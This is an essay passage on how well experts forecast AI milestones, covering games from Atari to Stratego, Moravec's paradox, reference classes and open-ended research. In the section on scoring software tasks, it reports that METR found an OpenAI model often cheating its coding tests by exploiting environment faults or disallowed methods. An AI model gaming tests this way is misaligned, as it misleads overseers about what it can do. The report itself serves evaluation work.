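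Grace (2020), in *Atari early*, worked through one of the tasks in detail. It required AI to outperform professional game testers on all Atari games with no game-specific knowledge. DeepMind had just announced Agent57, a program that beat a human baseline on the 57 games researchers usually test. She asked whether that was enough:

- The human baseline came from professional testers for at least 49 of the games, and probably from similar players for the rest.
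- The system did not seem to use game-specific knowledge, on a reasonable reading of the phrase.
- There are hundreds of Atari games, but researchers had picked 50 of the 57 at random from a list of suitable ones. A program that could play all of those could probably play the others without much further work.

Grace concluded that the task was more likely than not feasible by April 2020. The third step relied on the definition, because nobody had shown a program playing every Atari game, and she had to judge whether a good laboratory could build one within a year. The respondents' median forecast was ten years. By her judgment, the task took about four years to become feasible, so the error ratio was about 0.4 and their date was much too late.

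Levermore looked at the same task almost three years later and marked it as not achieved. If he is right, the forecast could still prove too early. Respondents had given the task only a 10% chance by his cutoff, so accepting Grace's verdict would change its squared error from 0.01 to 0.81. That would worsen the score for all 32 tasks from 0.21 to about 0.235, and for the seven games from 0.11 to about 0.22. Whether the researchers' forecasts about games look good or mediocre therefore depends on one disagreement about what a laboratory could have done.

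Grace left other games open, including poker, because she was unsure whether beating elite professionals at six-player Texas hold'em meant that a program could win the World Series of Poker, which includes several forms of the game. She also noticed that the Angry Birds contest was citing the survey's forecast as pressure to do better. A published forecast can change how hard people work on a problem, so even a question that leaves out companies' choices can influence those choices.

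Levermore suggested asking respondents what will have happened instead of what will be feasible. Their forecasts would be easier to score, but respondents would again have to predict when a company would decide to work on the problem. A better survey could ask both questions, along with the chance that a well-resourced team will try. If the milestone then came early, a scorer could see whether respondents had misjudged how long the work would take or what companies would choose to work on.

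Forecasters could also measure effort directly. In *Modeling Progress in AI*, Brundage proposed tracking several "states of the art" for each task, such as the best result on an ordinary computer and the best on the largest cluster. He noted that researchers who study clean-energy technology measure effort by funding, and suggested using research years, adjusted for quality, for AI. With such data, a forecaster could have predicted how many more research years Go needed at a given level of computing power, and let others estimate when that research would be done.

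### Effort on general AI in 2026

The richest companies are already working on general AI, so in that sense the first wait is over. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the four companies' planned capital expenditure for the year is $725 billion, 77% more than the $410 billion of the year before. Much of this pays for data centres that serve existing customers, so the total overstates the effort on general AI. Even so, it leaves little room for a surprise like the one DeepMind caused in Go, with a team perhaps ten times the size of its rivals'. A tenfold increase on $725 billion would be more than $7 trillion a year.

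People who forecast a date for general AI before the spending boom, in 2016 for example, may not have foreseen how much money companies would put into it. If so, their forecasts may prove too late for the same reason as Coulom's. Forecasters who revised their dates after seeing the money have already corrected for at least part of this.

Neglect could still matter on a smaller scale. Companies may be spending heavily on one approach while a few researchers work on another that turns out to be necessary. Wu beat Arimaa with an experiment that happened to work, and knowing the total spending on the game would not have helped an observer predict when he would try it.

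Effort can also fall. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that in August 2026 the company paused for two weeks the reinforcement-learning training meant for deployed models, and held back its largest planned run until August 28. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company had paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September, the Associated Press article *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

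Pauses of a few weeks hardly affect a forecast measured in years, but frequent pauses would. If they took up one month in every four, two years of work would take two years and eight months. The timing also matters, because the actual pauses followed safety problems with the most capable models. Companies took up Go and chess more eagerly as success came closer. But if dangerous incidents become more common as general AI gets closer, developers or governments may slow the work just when the least technical work remains. The history of game-playing AI has no example of such a slowdown, because a strong Go program gave nobody a reason to stop work on it.

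A forecaster can deal with this by stating the assumption. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts and scenarios, makes its forecasts conditional on progress going as fast as is feasible. In early 2026 it reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. A reader who expects regulation or long pauses can accept the conditional date and still expect the milestone to come later.

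To turn such a forecast into an unconditional one, the reader also needs the chance that work goes ahead at full speed and the chance of the outcome if it does not. For example, if an automated coder by mid-2028 has a 50% chance with full-speed work and a 10% chance otherwise, and the reader puts the chance of full-speed work at 70%, the overall chance is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.38, or 38%. Anyone who quotes the 50% without its condition is in effect assuming that nothing will slow the work down.

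A forecaster can excuse a wrong conditional forecast by deciding afterwards that the condition wasn't met. The pauses of August and September raise the question of whether work went "as fast as feasible", and a forecaster should decide in advance how long a pause has to last before it cancels the forecast. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how expected dates change under different investment, strategic and diplomatic scenarios. If forecasters publish a date for each scenario, scorers can later pick the scenario closest to what happened and use its date to check the technical judgment.

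## Checking which games and tasks were thought hard

A forecaster can get the dates of milestones wrong but their order right, or get both wrong. Suppose someone thinks general AI needs three abilities, and expects machines to describe photographs in 5 years, translate novels in 10 and play championship chess in 20. If each ability takes twice as long as expected, the forecaster can notice the error when machines first describe photographs after 10 years, double the other estimates, and correctly expect the last ability after 40. But suppose chess takes 20 years, as expected, while translation takes 50 and describing photographs takes 55. The forecaster will see machines achieve the ability that was supposed to be hardest and think general AI has arrived, when it is still 35 years away.

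General AI needs every ability on the list, so it can't arrive before the last of them. Early results help the forecaster correct a forecast if only its dates are wrong, but they can make it worse if it has the wrong order in which the abilities arrive.

### Chess as the core of intelligence

Many early AI researchers made an order error of this kind about chess. According to a 1983 account by Feigenbaum and McCorduck, which Muehlhauser quotes, these researchers believed that a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour. They expected to isolate these principles in chess as easily as anywhere else and then apply them to other work. Feigenbaum and McCorduck mention the objection that some brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional and some brilliant people play chess badly, but treat it as hindsight.

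The success of search made the belief hard to hold. A chess program lists its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, and continues for several turns. It scores the resulting positions, largely by counting pieces, and works backwards, assuming each side chooses its best move. This takes a lot of calculation and some knowledge of chess, but no other knowledge. Deep Blue beat Kasparov this way but could not be used for other tasks, such as translating a sentence.

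Early researchers thought that anyone who understood how people play great chess would understand intelligence. Deep Blue did not strictly test that claim, because it reached championship level through search, which does not explain how a grandmaster picks a move. The researchers' mistake was to assume that a machine could play great chess only the way people do. *Chess as THE prototypical problem for AI* (2022), a post on the blog New Savanna, goes further and argues that chess is a very specialised domain, not characteristic of human thought at all.

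### Moravec's paradox and its explanations

The roboticist Hans Moravec proposed nearly the opposite order in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that it was comparatively easy to get computers to perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. This is Moravec's paradox, which people often shorten to the claim that whatever is hard for humans is easy for AI, and vice versa.

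*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* quotes Moravec's evolutionary explanation. He argued that the sensory and motor parts of the brain contain a billion years of experience of surviving in the world, so people perceive and move extremely well without noticing the effort. Abstract thought, which he called "the thinnest veneer of human thought", may be less than 100,000 years old, and it feels difficult because people are still bad at it.

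Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, accepts part of this but points out that the genome is too small to store such experience directly. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses held one byte, the brain would hold 100 terabytes. Erdil puts the human genome at about 400 megabytes, 250,000 times less. Evolution must therefore have improved the brain's design and how it learns, while each person learns the details during their lifetime. Erdil expects a skill to be hard for AI if it is old and also strongly affected survival and reproduction. Nearly everyone is good at such skills, so people judge them easy. AI should sooner master skills in which the best people far outperform the median person after equal training.

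Other explanations do not depend on evolution. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) treats data abundance and tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into words, as separate factors. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* suggests that feedback matters. A chess program can play millions of games and learn immediately who won each one, but no program can write millions of legal arguments and get an immediate, accurate verdict on each. Researchers' choices could also matter, since a problem that nobody works on will look hard.

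| Explanation | What AI should master early | A case that fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Recent skills, such as chess and mathematics | Object recognition, an old skill that improved sharply around 2012 |
| Data | Skills with many recorded examples, such as writing | Games that programs learned by playing themselves |
| Cheap simulation and feedback | Games with exact rules | School essays, which have no automatic judge |
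| Researchers' choices | Whatever attracted the most work | Self-driving cars, which companies tested for over 15 years |

None of the four explanations covers every case, but they can be combined. Erdil combines evolution with data, and expects AI to master a skill early if evolution has done little to improve it and a machine can train on far more examples than a person sees in a lifetime.

### Whether anyone has tested it

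*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as playing tic-tac-toe or measuring the brightness of an image. Many others are hard for both, such as predicting share prices or deciphering lost scripts. Researchers find both kinds uninteresting and talk about tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other.

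Such selection can make Moravec's paradox appear even when difficulty for people and difficulty for AI are unrelated. For example, if 100 tasks include 25 in each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for AI, the correlation between the two kinds of difficulty is zero. But if researchers discuss all 50 tasks on which people and AI differ, and only 5 of the 25 that are easy for both and 5 of the 25 that are hard for both, the correlation among those 60 tasks is (5 × 5 − 25 × 25) ÷ (30 × 30) = −0.67, which looks like strong support for the paradox.

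A defender can reply that Moravec was only comparing reasoning tests and board games with perception and movement, not making a claim about all tasks. Selection doesn't affect a comparison between two named groups in the same way. But this narrower claim is less useful, because a forecaster can't use it to rank two office jobs. The evidence also allows a weaker claim, that people's sense of difficulty is a poor guide to what will be difficult for AI. Erdil says the correlation between the two is weak at best.

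*Investigating Human--AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) supports the weaker claim. It used 100 puzzles and measured difficulty for people by how long they took over correct answers, and for models by how much text they generated while reasoning. Within each family of puzzles, people and models tended to find the same ones hard. Across all the puzzles, the correlation between human and model difficulty was negative, because arithmetic was the hardest family for people and the easiest for every model, while mazes were the hardest for models and easier than average for people. The overall correlation therefore depends on which families the researchers included, and the paradox has the same problem because it depends on which tasks are compared.

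Office-style computer work gave a different result. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), 76% of the tasks that people had predicted would be hard were hard for AI agents, compared with 57% of those predicted to be medium and 44% of those predicted to be easy. Contrary to the popular version of the paradox, people had some ability to predict which tasks AI agents would find harder. Their predictions failed mainly on the tasks they rated easy, many of which required close attention to the screen or precise timing.

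### Mathematics before laundry

Respondents to the 2016 survey put two tasks in the wrong order, an error that Moravec's rule would have prevented. According to Asterisk's table, the median respondent expected AI to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, and to match the top competitors in the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition, in 2051. In 2022, the median for both was 2027. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, now says language models can solve gold-medal problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad but can't write down the answer with a pencil. It still lists washing dishes and making a peanut butter sandwich as exceptionally difficult for machines.

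This is some evidence against the claim in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that the paradox has no predictive power. In December 2024 Erdil also used the evolutionary argument to place mathematics, software engineering and writing among the next tasks for AI, and the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons later. But chatbots were already fluent by then, so on language he was explaining a known result. Also, a company that builds robots has a reason to stress how hard robotics is.

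A recent result in robotics shows why "perception and movement" is too broad a category. In November 2025 a small drone from Delft University of Technology won a race in Abu Dhabi, beating several human champions. Popular Science's *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* calls it the first win by an AI-controlled drone over a human pilot in an international competition. Racing requires fast vision and control, so the popular version of the paradox implies that AI would master it late. Erdil's version fits the result better, because people did not evolve to fly drones with joysticks and video goggles.

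The lag in robotics affects some definitions of general AI more than others. HLMI requires machines to do every task, including laundry, so a single manual skill they lack can delay it. General AI defined by intellectual work could arrive first, although even desk work needs some of the visual skill that *OSWorld 2.0* found lacking.

### Why the number of possible games is a poor guide

Experts often correctly predicted the order in which games would fall to AI. In 1997, people who knew Go expected it to fall later than chess, and it did. The 2016 respondents expected poker to fall first of their seven games, and by February 2023 it was the only one that had. Bridge was an exception. Zia Mahmood withdrew his bet against bridge programs because they were improving so fast, yet Go fell when bridge still had not.

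People often explain this order by the size of the *game tree*, the set of all possible sequences of play. Chess has about 35 moves available at each turn and about 80 turns in a game, which gives about 35⁸⁰, or 10¹²³, possible games. Go has about 250 moves at each turn and 150 turns, which gives about 250¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁶⁰.

For bridge, three numbers give an upper limit:

- The cards can fall in 5.4 × 10²⁸ ways.
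- The players can bid in 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ ways.
- Four players can each play 13 cards in at most (13!)⁴, or 1.5 × 10³⁹, orders.

Multiplying these gives about 10¹¹⁵.

| Game | Approximate size of the tree | Program beat the best humans |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge, one deal | At most 10¹¹⁵ | Not by 2017 |
| Chess | 10¹²³ | 1997 |
| Go | 10³⁶⁰ | 2016 |
| Poker, two players, no limit | Depends on the number of chips | 2017 |

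Ranking games by size correctly puts chess before Go, but it wrongly puts bridge before both. Researchers' neglect may have delayed progress on bridge, but size is a poor measure of difficulty for other reasons too. In two-player hold'em, the cards can be dealt in only about 5.6 × 10¹³ ways, and the rest of the game tree comes from the bets. Giving each player ten times as many chips makes the tree vastly larger but hardly changes the skill needed.

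A game with a tree as large as Go's can still be easy. In one invented example, two players take turns naming a number from 1 to 250, and the higher total after 150 turns wins. A child could play it perfectly by always saying 250.

How hard a game is for a program depends heavily on whether the program can judge a position without playing it out to the end. Counting pieces gives a useful first estimate of who is winning in chess, but counting stones is little help in Go. In poker and bridge, players can't see all the cards, so the value of an action depends on what each player may be holding and on what the others will infer from the action.

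Published figures for a game's size can also count different things. Российская газета's newspaper report *Искусственный интеллект впервые обыграл человека в военную игру Stratego* (2026) says that Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, has over 10⁶⁶ combinations and that this is far more than in chess, but it is far fewer than the 10¹²³ possible chess games. The Stratego figure matches the number of ways the two players can set up their 40 pieces each, which is about 1.4 × 10³³ squared.

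Stratego remained difficult for AI until 2026 because players can't see the identities of their opponent's pieces. The program Ataraxos beat the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer by 15 games to 1, with four draws. According to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026), its main advantage was a second neural network that estimated the identities of hidden pieces, so that it could search only the plausible positions.

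### Angry Birds

The worst error in the 2016 survey about the order in which AI would master games concerned Angry Birds. Researchers expected programs to win within about four years, but the milestone was still unmet in February 2023. According to Asterisk, it was the only one of the 32 tasks to fall outside the researchers' 90% range. In the 2022 survey, the median forecast for Angry Birds was 2024, the earliest for any task.

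The researchers could have looked at several years of results. At the first contest, in Sydney in 2012, teams had five weeks to write a program. The organiser, Jochen Renz, contrasted the game with chess, saying that "in Angry Birds you have no idea what will happen" (The Leader, *In the wild world of Angry Birds man triumphs over machine*). *Angry Birds as a Challenge for Artificial Intelligence* explains that outcomes were hard to predict because programs received only screenshots of the live game and had no access to its physics. They had to estimate what a shot would do to a tower of blocks.

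Even people close to the contest disagreed about how near success was. In July 2019, Renz, Ge and colleagues asked in *AI meets Angry Birds* whether AI could surpass humans that year. The team that won that year's contest wrote in University of Bamberg's *BamBirds win AI Birds Challenge!* that beating human champions would still take some time. *Hi-Phy* (2021) reports that no program had outperformed people in the human-against-machine matches held after every contest.

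There is good evidence that little effort has gone into Angry Birds. EPFL's *Angry Birds* describes a winning team that wrote its program partly in its spare time, and the University of Bamberg's *BamBirds Flying High* says the 2018 runner-up was a student team. No leading laboratory is known to have tried the game.

But small teams beat Arimaa in twelve years, whereas after ten years of Angry Birds contests they weren't close. Most programs just looked for a good shot with the current bird. The organisers then added deceptive levels, described in *Angry AI Birds*, on which this strategy works badly. Outside the contest, researchers built Phy-Q, a test made of 75 types of Angry Birds level, on which random play scores 0 and the average person scores 100. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023) gives the best program a score of 14, even though the average person is a much lower standard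 than the best players.

General-purpose models have done better, though not well enough. *DeepPHY* (Xu, Bu and colleagues, 2025) gave 17 models screenshots of 34 levels and asked for the angle and power of each shot. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, cleared 41% of the levels, while a human player cleared 65% and random shots cleared 18%. Nobody had trained these models for the game, so the result doesn't show what a determined laboratory could do.

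These are the most recent published figures for Angry Birds, and models have improved a great deal since. *Schema* (2026) describes a system using Claude Fable 5 that cleared all 183 public levels of ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, in 57% of the actions that people needed. Those games do not require a player to predict how a tower will collapse, but the result makes it plausible that a 2026 system built for Angry Birds could beat good players, and this may have become feasible without anyone checking.

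Another test, *LongPuzzleBench* (2026), suggests that some of the difficulty remains. No agent cleared more than four of eight hard levels of a bolt-moving puzzle. A human completed all eight, though only one person played each version. The agents did worst when they had to judge a move by the options it left open, which the deceptive levels of Angry Birds also require.

Giving the contestants an exact copy of the game's physics would help show why their programs kept losing. If small teams then quickly beat the best players, the main obstacle was the lack of a simulator rather than planning.

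### Counting the pairs

To score an order separately from the dates, take every pair of milestones and check whether the one expected earlier came earlier. Five milestones make ten pairs. These come from the 2016 survey, with Asterisk's dates:

| Milestone | Median forecast | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2019 |
| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | 2020 | Not by 2023 |
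| Sort unfamiliar objects into classes | Mid-2020 | 2021 |
| Learn to sort very long lists of numbers | 2021 | 2022 |
| Write a school history essay | 2023 | 2023 |

Poker was expected first and came first, so its four pairs are right. Angry Birds was expected before the other three but came after them, so those three pairs are wrong. The remaining three pairs are right, which makes seven right and three wrong in total.

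*Kendall's tau* turns the count into a score between −1 and 1:

tau = (pairs right − pairs wrong) ÷ all pairs = (7 − 3) ÷ 10 = 0.4

A perfect order scores 1, a reversed order scores −1, and random guesses average 0. *No Plan, Yet Human* (2026) uses the same measure to check whether 24 planning puzzles have the same order of difficulty for a robotics model as for people.

Five milestones are too few to show skill. They can come in 120 orders, and 29 of those agree with the forecast on at least seven pairs, so a random guess would do this well about 24% of the time. The result also depends on which milestones are chosen. Replacing the essay with writing simple Python programs, which researchers expected in 2026 and AI achieved in 2021, changes the count to five pairs right, four wrong and one tied, for a tau of 0.1.

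Using all 32 tasks avoids that choice. They form 496 pairs, but 293 can't be used to test the ranking, because neither task had been achieved or because the forecasts or outcomes were tied. The researchers ranked 134 of the other 203 correctly, or 66%, where guessing would give about half. They had some idea of the order, which is consistent with Levermore's finding that their forecasts scored worse when he shuffled them.

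Most of the errors involved the same 14 tasks. In 48 of the 69 wrong pairs, the task that came first was one of six that researchers had expected AI to manage in 2026, including transcribing speech, answering open-ended questions and writing simple Python. The task that lagged in those pairs was one of eight they had expected sooner, including folding laundry and playing StarCraft II and Angry Birds.

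## Comparing games with open-ended work

The researchers in the 2016 survey gave too early a date for AI beating the best StarCraft II players and too late a date for AI writing simple Python. Using the StarCraft error to correct the Python forecast would have made that forecast worse. Using the record on games to correct a forecast of general AI is a larger extrapolation, and it is reasonable only if the same causes produce both sets of errors.

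### Choosing a reference class

An insurer can predict a driver's accidents from those of similar drivers because the same things, such as traffic and inexperience, cause accidents for all of them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecast from a reference class is only as accurate as the causes of the past events are similar to those of the event being forecast. They place coin tosses at the reliable end of a spectrum, car accidents a little further along, and geopolitical events much further. DeepMind built AlphaGo and is now trying to build general AI, but that surface similarity matters here only if whatever led people to misjudge when AlphaGo would arrive also leads them to misjudge when general AI will.

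Some errors come from forecasters' habits. Scott Alexander suspected that people name a sensible-sounding number of years whatever the question, a habit that would affect forecasts on any topic. Other errors depend on the task being forecast. A Go program can improve through millions of practice games, and a forecaster who underestimates this will predict too late a date, but the same mistake is possible only for work that allows such practice.

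Even a careful forecaster can usually defend several classes. The philosopher Alan Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, points out that the probability of an event can change with the way one classifies it. He argues that this troubles every major interpretation of probability, including the view that probabilities are degrees of belief. Suppose someone in 2026 expects general AI in ten years:

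- The Go forecasts scored earlier have a geometric mean error ratio of 0.43, which would shorten the wait to about four years.
- The chess forecasts have a geometric mean of 0.90, which would shorten it to nine.
- Simon's twenty-year forecast of 1960 for all human work has a ratio of at least 66 ÷ 20 = 3.3, which would lengthen it to at least 33.

Freitas Groff (2023) found an even wider spread in estimates of the chance that general AI causes human extinction by 2070, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how reference classes were chosen and combined. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that extinction has no usable reference class, though they call this a matter of degree. Arrival dates are easier to estimate from reference classes, because many technologies have arrived but none has caused human extinction.

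A comparison between games and open-ended work is easier to check if it names the cause the two are supposed to share. Extra computing power brings diminishing returns in chess, and an undated post from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, considers whether the same is true of designing better machines. If the rate of improvement is proportional only to the logarithm of a machine's intelligence, that intelligence grows barely faster than linearly. The post calls this plausible but says nobody can know for sure. Naming diminishing returns as the shared cause gives readers a specific claim to dispute, which they don't get from the bare statement that AI researchers were wrong about chess.

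### Six features of games

Six features of games helped programs to win and helped forecasters to date the wins. Other kinds of work have them only in part:

| Feature | Software engineering | Scientific research | Physical work | Error if a forecaster wrongly assumes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | For the programming language, but not for what users want | No, because researchers choose the question and the evidence | For the laws of physics, but every site is different | Too soon |
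| Cheap, exact simulator | For running code, but not for its users | For some experiments on computers | Approximate at best | Too soon |
| Automatic score | Tests, if nobody can cheat them | For a minority of problems | For some tasks, such as a race | Too soon |
| Unlimited self-play | For some contests, such as attack and defence | Rarely | No, because machines wear out and take time | Too soon |
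| Human rating scale | Roughly, in hours of human work | Reviewers' scores, which vary a lot | For a few sports and trades | Either way |
| One agreed finish | No | No | For single tasks | Either way |

The last column applies to someone who expects the work to go as it did in games. A forecaster who already knows that plumbing has no exact simulator will have given a later date for that reason, so moving the date again would count the same fact twice.

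The rules of paid work change as AI improves, whereas the rules of chess stayed the same between Simon's forecast and Deep Blue's win. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra discusses a proposal to track the share of live issues that AI solves on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Once AI can handle one type of issue, people will give it every issue of that type, leaving the ones it can't solve. Someone who predicted when AI would reach a given share could find that share harder to reach even as AI improved. Narayanan makes a similar point about running a company, since success means having an edge over competitors who can use the same AI.

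A Go program's model of the game is exact because the rules fully define the game. The writer George Gilder, cited in Mind Matters (2021), says that in Go the map is the territory. This makes practice very easy. DeepMind's AlphaZero needed less than 24 hours of training, without any human games, to decisively beat the leading chess program, according to *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*.

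Parts of software engineering allow AI to practise much as it does in games. Narayanan praises the Cyber Grand Challenge, which the American defence research agency DARPA ended in 2016, for setting automated systems against one another in attack and defence. But while a computer can run code exactly, it cannot simulate the company that will use it. Narayanan expects AI to learn many rare cases only by doing real tasks inside organisations, where data accumulate slowly and people may not want to be test subjects. He adds that errors do more harm there than in a practice game, since a program that books the wrong flight wastes someone's money.

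Practising research is even slower. In an experiment described below, an AI agent's last test of one idea took nine hours on three graphics chips. At that rate, it could run fewer than a thousand tests a year one after another, while AlphaGo probably played a hundred million games. More hardware would allow more tests at once, but closing a gap that large would be expensive.

### A score that depends on the scorer

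Software tests look like the score of a game, because a program either passes or fails. METR (2026), a non-profit group that evaluates AI systems, found in June how much can depend on what counts as a pass. METR gives models over a hundred coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes. From the results it estimates the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, by exploiting faults in the test environment or by using methods the task did not allow. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

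| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest figure for the horizon is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of about 4.6 doublings. If the horizon doubled every four months, someone extending the trend from the same test could reach dates about a year and a half apart, depending on which figure they used. In Go, by contrast, the rules determine whether a move is legal, and anyone counting the games between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol would get the same 4–1 result.

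METR does not treat any of these numbers as a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other test scores and the long-term trend. The result comes from a single model, which had the highest cheating rate METR had detected in a public model on that test set-up, and METR thinks the wording of tasks and prompts can affect the rate. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. Forecasts about software are therefore likely to have larger errors in both directions than forecasts about a game with a rating scale, but this is not a reason to expect earlier or later dates.

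### Research without an automatic score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an AI agent on work that has no automatic score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data that differ from what it was built for. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate budget for graphics chips to write a paper on each. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the results.

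They rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents managed the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and the researchers had to fix only one technical fault, in the software that ran the agents. But the agents tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them too quickly, and each used less than half of its budget for model use. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few signals that failed and concluded that no such signal could work, which its reviewer called a "'proof by example' fallacy". AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults during the work, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

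Twelve of the collaborators made predictions before seeing any results. Nine of the eleven who answered one question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix, which was too pessimistic about the engineering. The median forecast for at least a weak acceptance was 30%, which looks reasonable after two rejections. So even within one project, the forecasters underestimated AI on the part a computer can check but not on the part that needs judgment.

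Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The agents also had to submit something, which may have encouraged them to write up negative results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's software and saw similar failures. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, whose AI research abilities the company had deliberately limited. They disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence.

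Human reviewers do not provide a reliable rating scale for research either. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. A forecast that AI will write a paper good enough for a leading conference could therefore come true because a developer submitted many weak papers and one was accepted. Someone who counted that paper would date the milestone years earlier than someone who required reliably good research.

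### From code to working software

A stronger move in Go brings a program closer to winning, with no later stage in which the benefit can disappear. Software development does have later stages, and Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured their effect in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted AI coding tools and compared each with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, when undetected AI use was less likely.

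Developers who adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made about 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes). They worked on 50% more projects and produced 30% more releases, the finished versions offered to users. The number of new apps rose in four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. A forecaster who correctly predicted the increase in coding, and assumed finished software would increase as much, would have overestimated how quickly finished software would increase.

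Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by people's remaining work, such as reviewing code. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weights, shows the effect:

output = (½*x*⁻³ + ½*h*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here *x* is the amount of code, *h* is human effort, and the exponent −3 comes from 1 − 1 ÷ 0.25. If both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%.

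The data cover only public projects, and the study measures quality indirectly, through ratings and downloads. The estimate for releases leaves out most developers because they had published no releases in the weeks before adopting the tools. The sample ends with adoptions in December 2025, so the figures are little evidence about 2026 models.

The gap also doesn't show that general AI is far away. In the model, output is limited because people still do part of the work, but general AI could do that part too. If AI took over the last human stage, output could rise suddenly, and anyone who had extrapolated from the slow trend in releases would have predicted too late a date.

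### Why keep games in the class

Game forecasts are among the few AI forecasts that looked many years ahead and have clear outcomes. Without them, we would mainly have forecasts of benchmark scores, which usually look only a few years ahead, and forecasts of general AI, whose predicted dates can so far only be shown to have been too early. Game forecasts can at least show how far off informed people can be. In 1982, chess specialists disagreed by more than fifteen years about the date of an event that was fifteen years away, and forecasters of general AI have no reason to be more certain.

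Some valuable work is also becoming more like a game. Developers can train a model by letting it attempt a problem many times and rewarding the attempts that pass an automatic check. Tests can check many programs, and a proof-checking program can verify each step of a formal mathematical proof. Kirgis and colleagues list several cases in which agents did very well on research that a computer could score, including one where they beat a human baseline at speeding up the training of a small language model. For work like this, forecasters may repeat Coulom's error and underestimate how fast a system improves once it can easily practice many times.

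More kinds of work could become checkable. Kirgis and colleagues think an AI judge that reliably recognised good research could drive quick progress, because developers could train agents using its verdicts. In their main runs, the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft. But both papers were poor, so nobody can tell whether the reviewer recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper.

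### Why leave them out

Narayanan and Kapoor's standard, that the causes must be alike, is a reason not to use games to forecast AI's progress in most other work. Tests often leave out the skills that matter most in a job. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4, which reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam. The exam stresses knowledge of the subject over practical skills that are much harder to test, so the score is very weak evidence of whether AI can practise law. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* contrasts chess with tasks in which knowledge matters at least as much as computing power. Such knowledge is often specific to one place or trade, and a machine can't acquire it by playing against itself.

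Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case concerns when AI will affect society rather than when general AI will arrive. In a later restatement on AI as Normal Technology, they stress the many causal steps between better AI and those effects. Slow adoption would delay the automation of labour, but AI could become able to do all intellectual work before most employers used it. This part of their case is relevant to the date of general AI only if AI must be in use before it can learn the work. Narayanan told Cotra that substantial generalisation from games to more open-ended tasks, or truly convincing simulations, would count against this view. The rejected papers are consistent with it, but he and Kapoor helped write that study, so it is not an independent test.

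Some supposed differences between games and the world have mattered less than critics expected. Mind Matters quotes Noam Brown, then a doctoral student, complaining in 2018 that most real strategic interactions involve hidden information and that most AI researchers had neglected it. A year later his program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker. A critic who points to a missing feature therefore also has to show that it slows progress.

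If the objection is right, it applies to chess as much as to Go. People who expect general AI late could not cite Simon's ten-year forecast for chess as evidence, and people who expect it early could not cite Coulom's ten-year forecast for Go.

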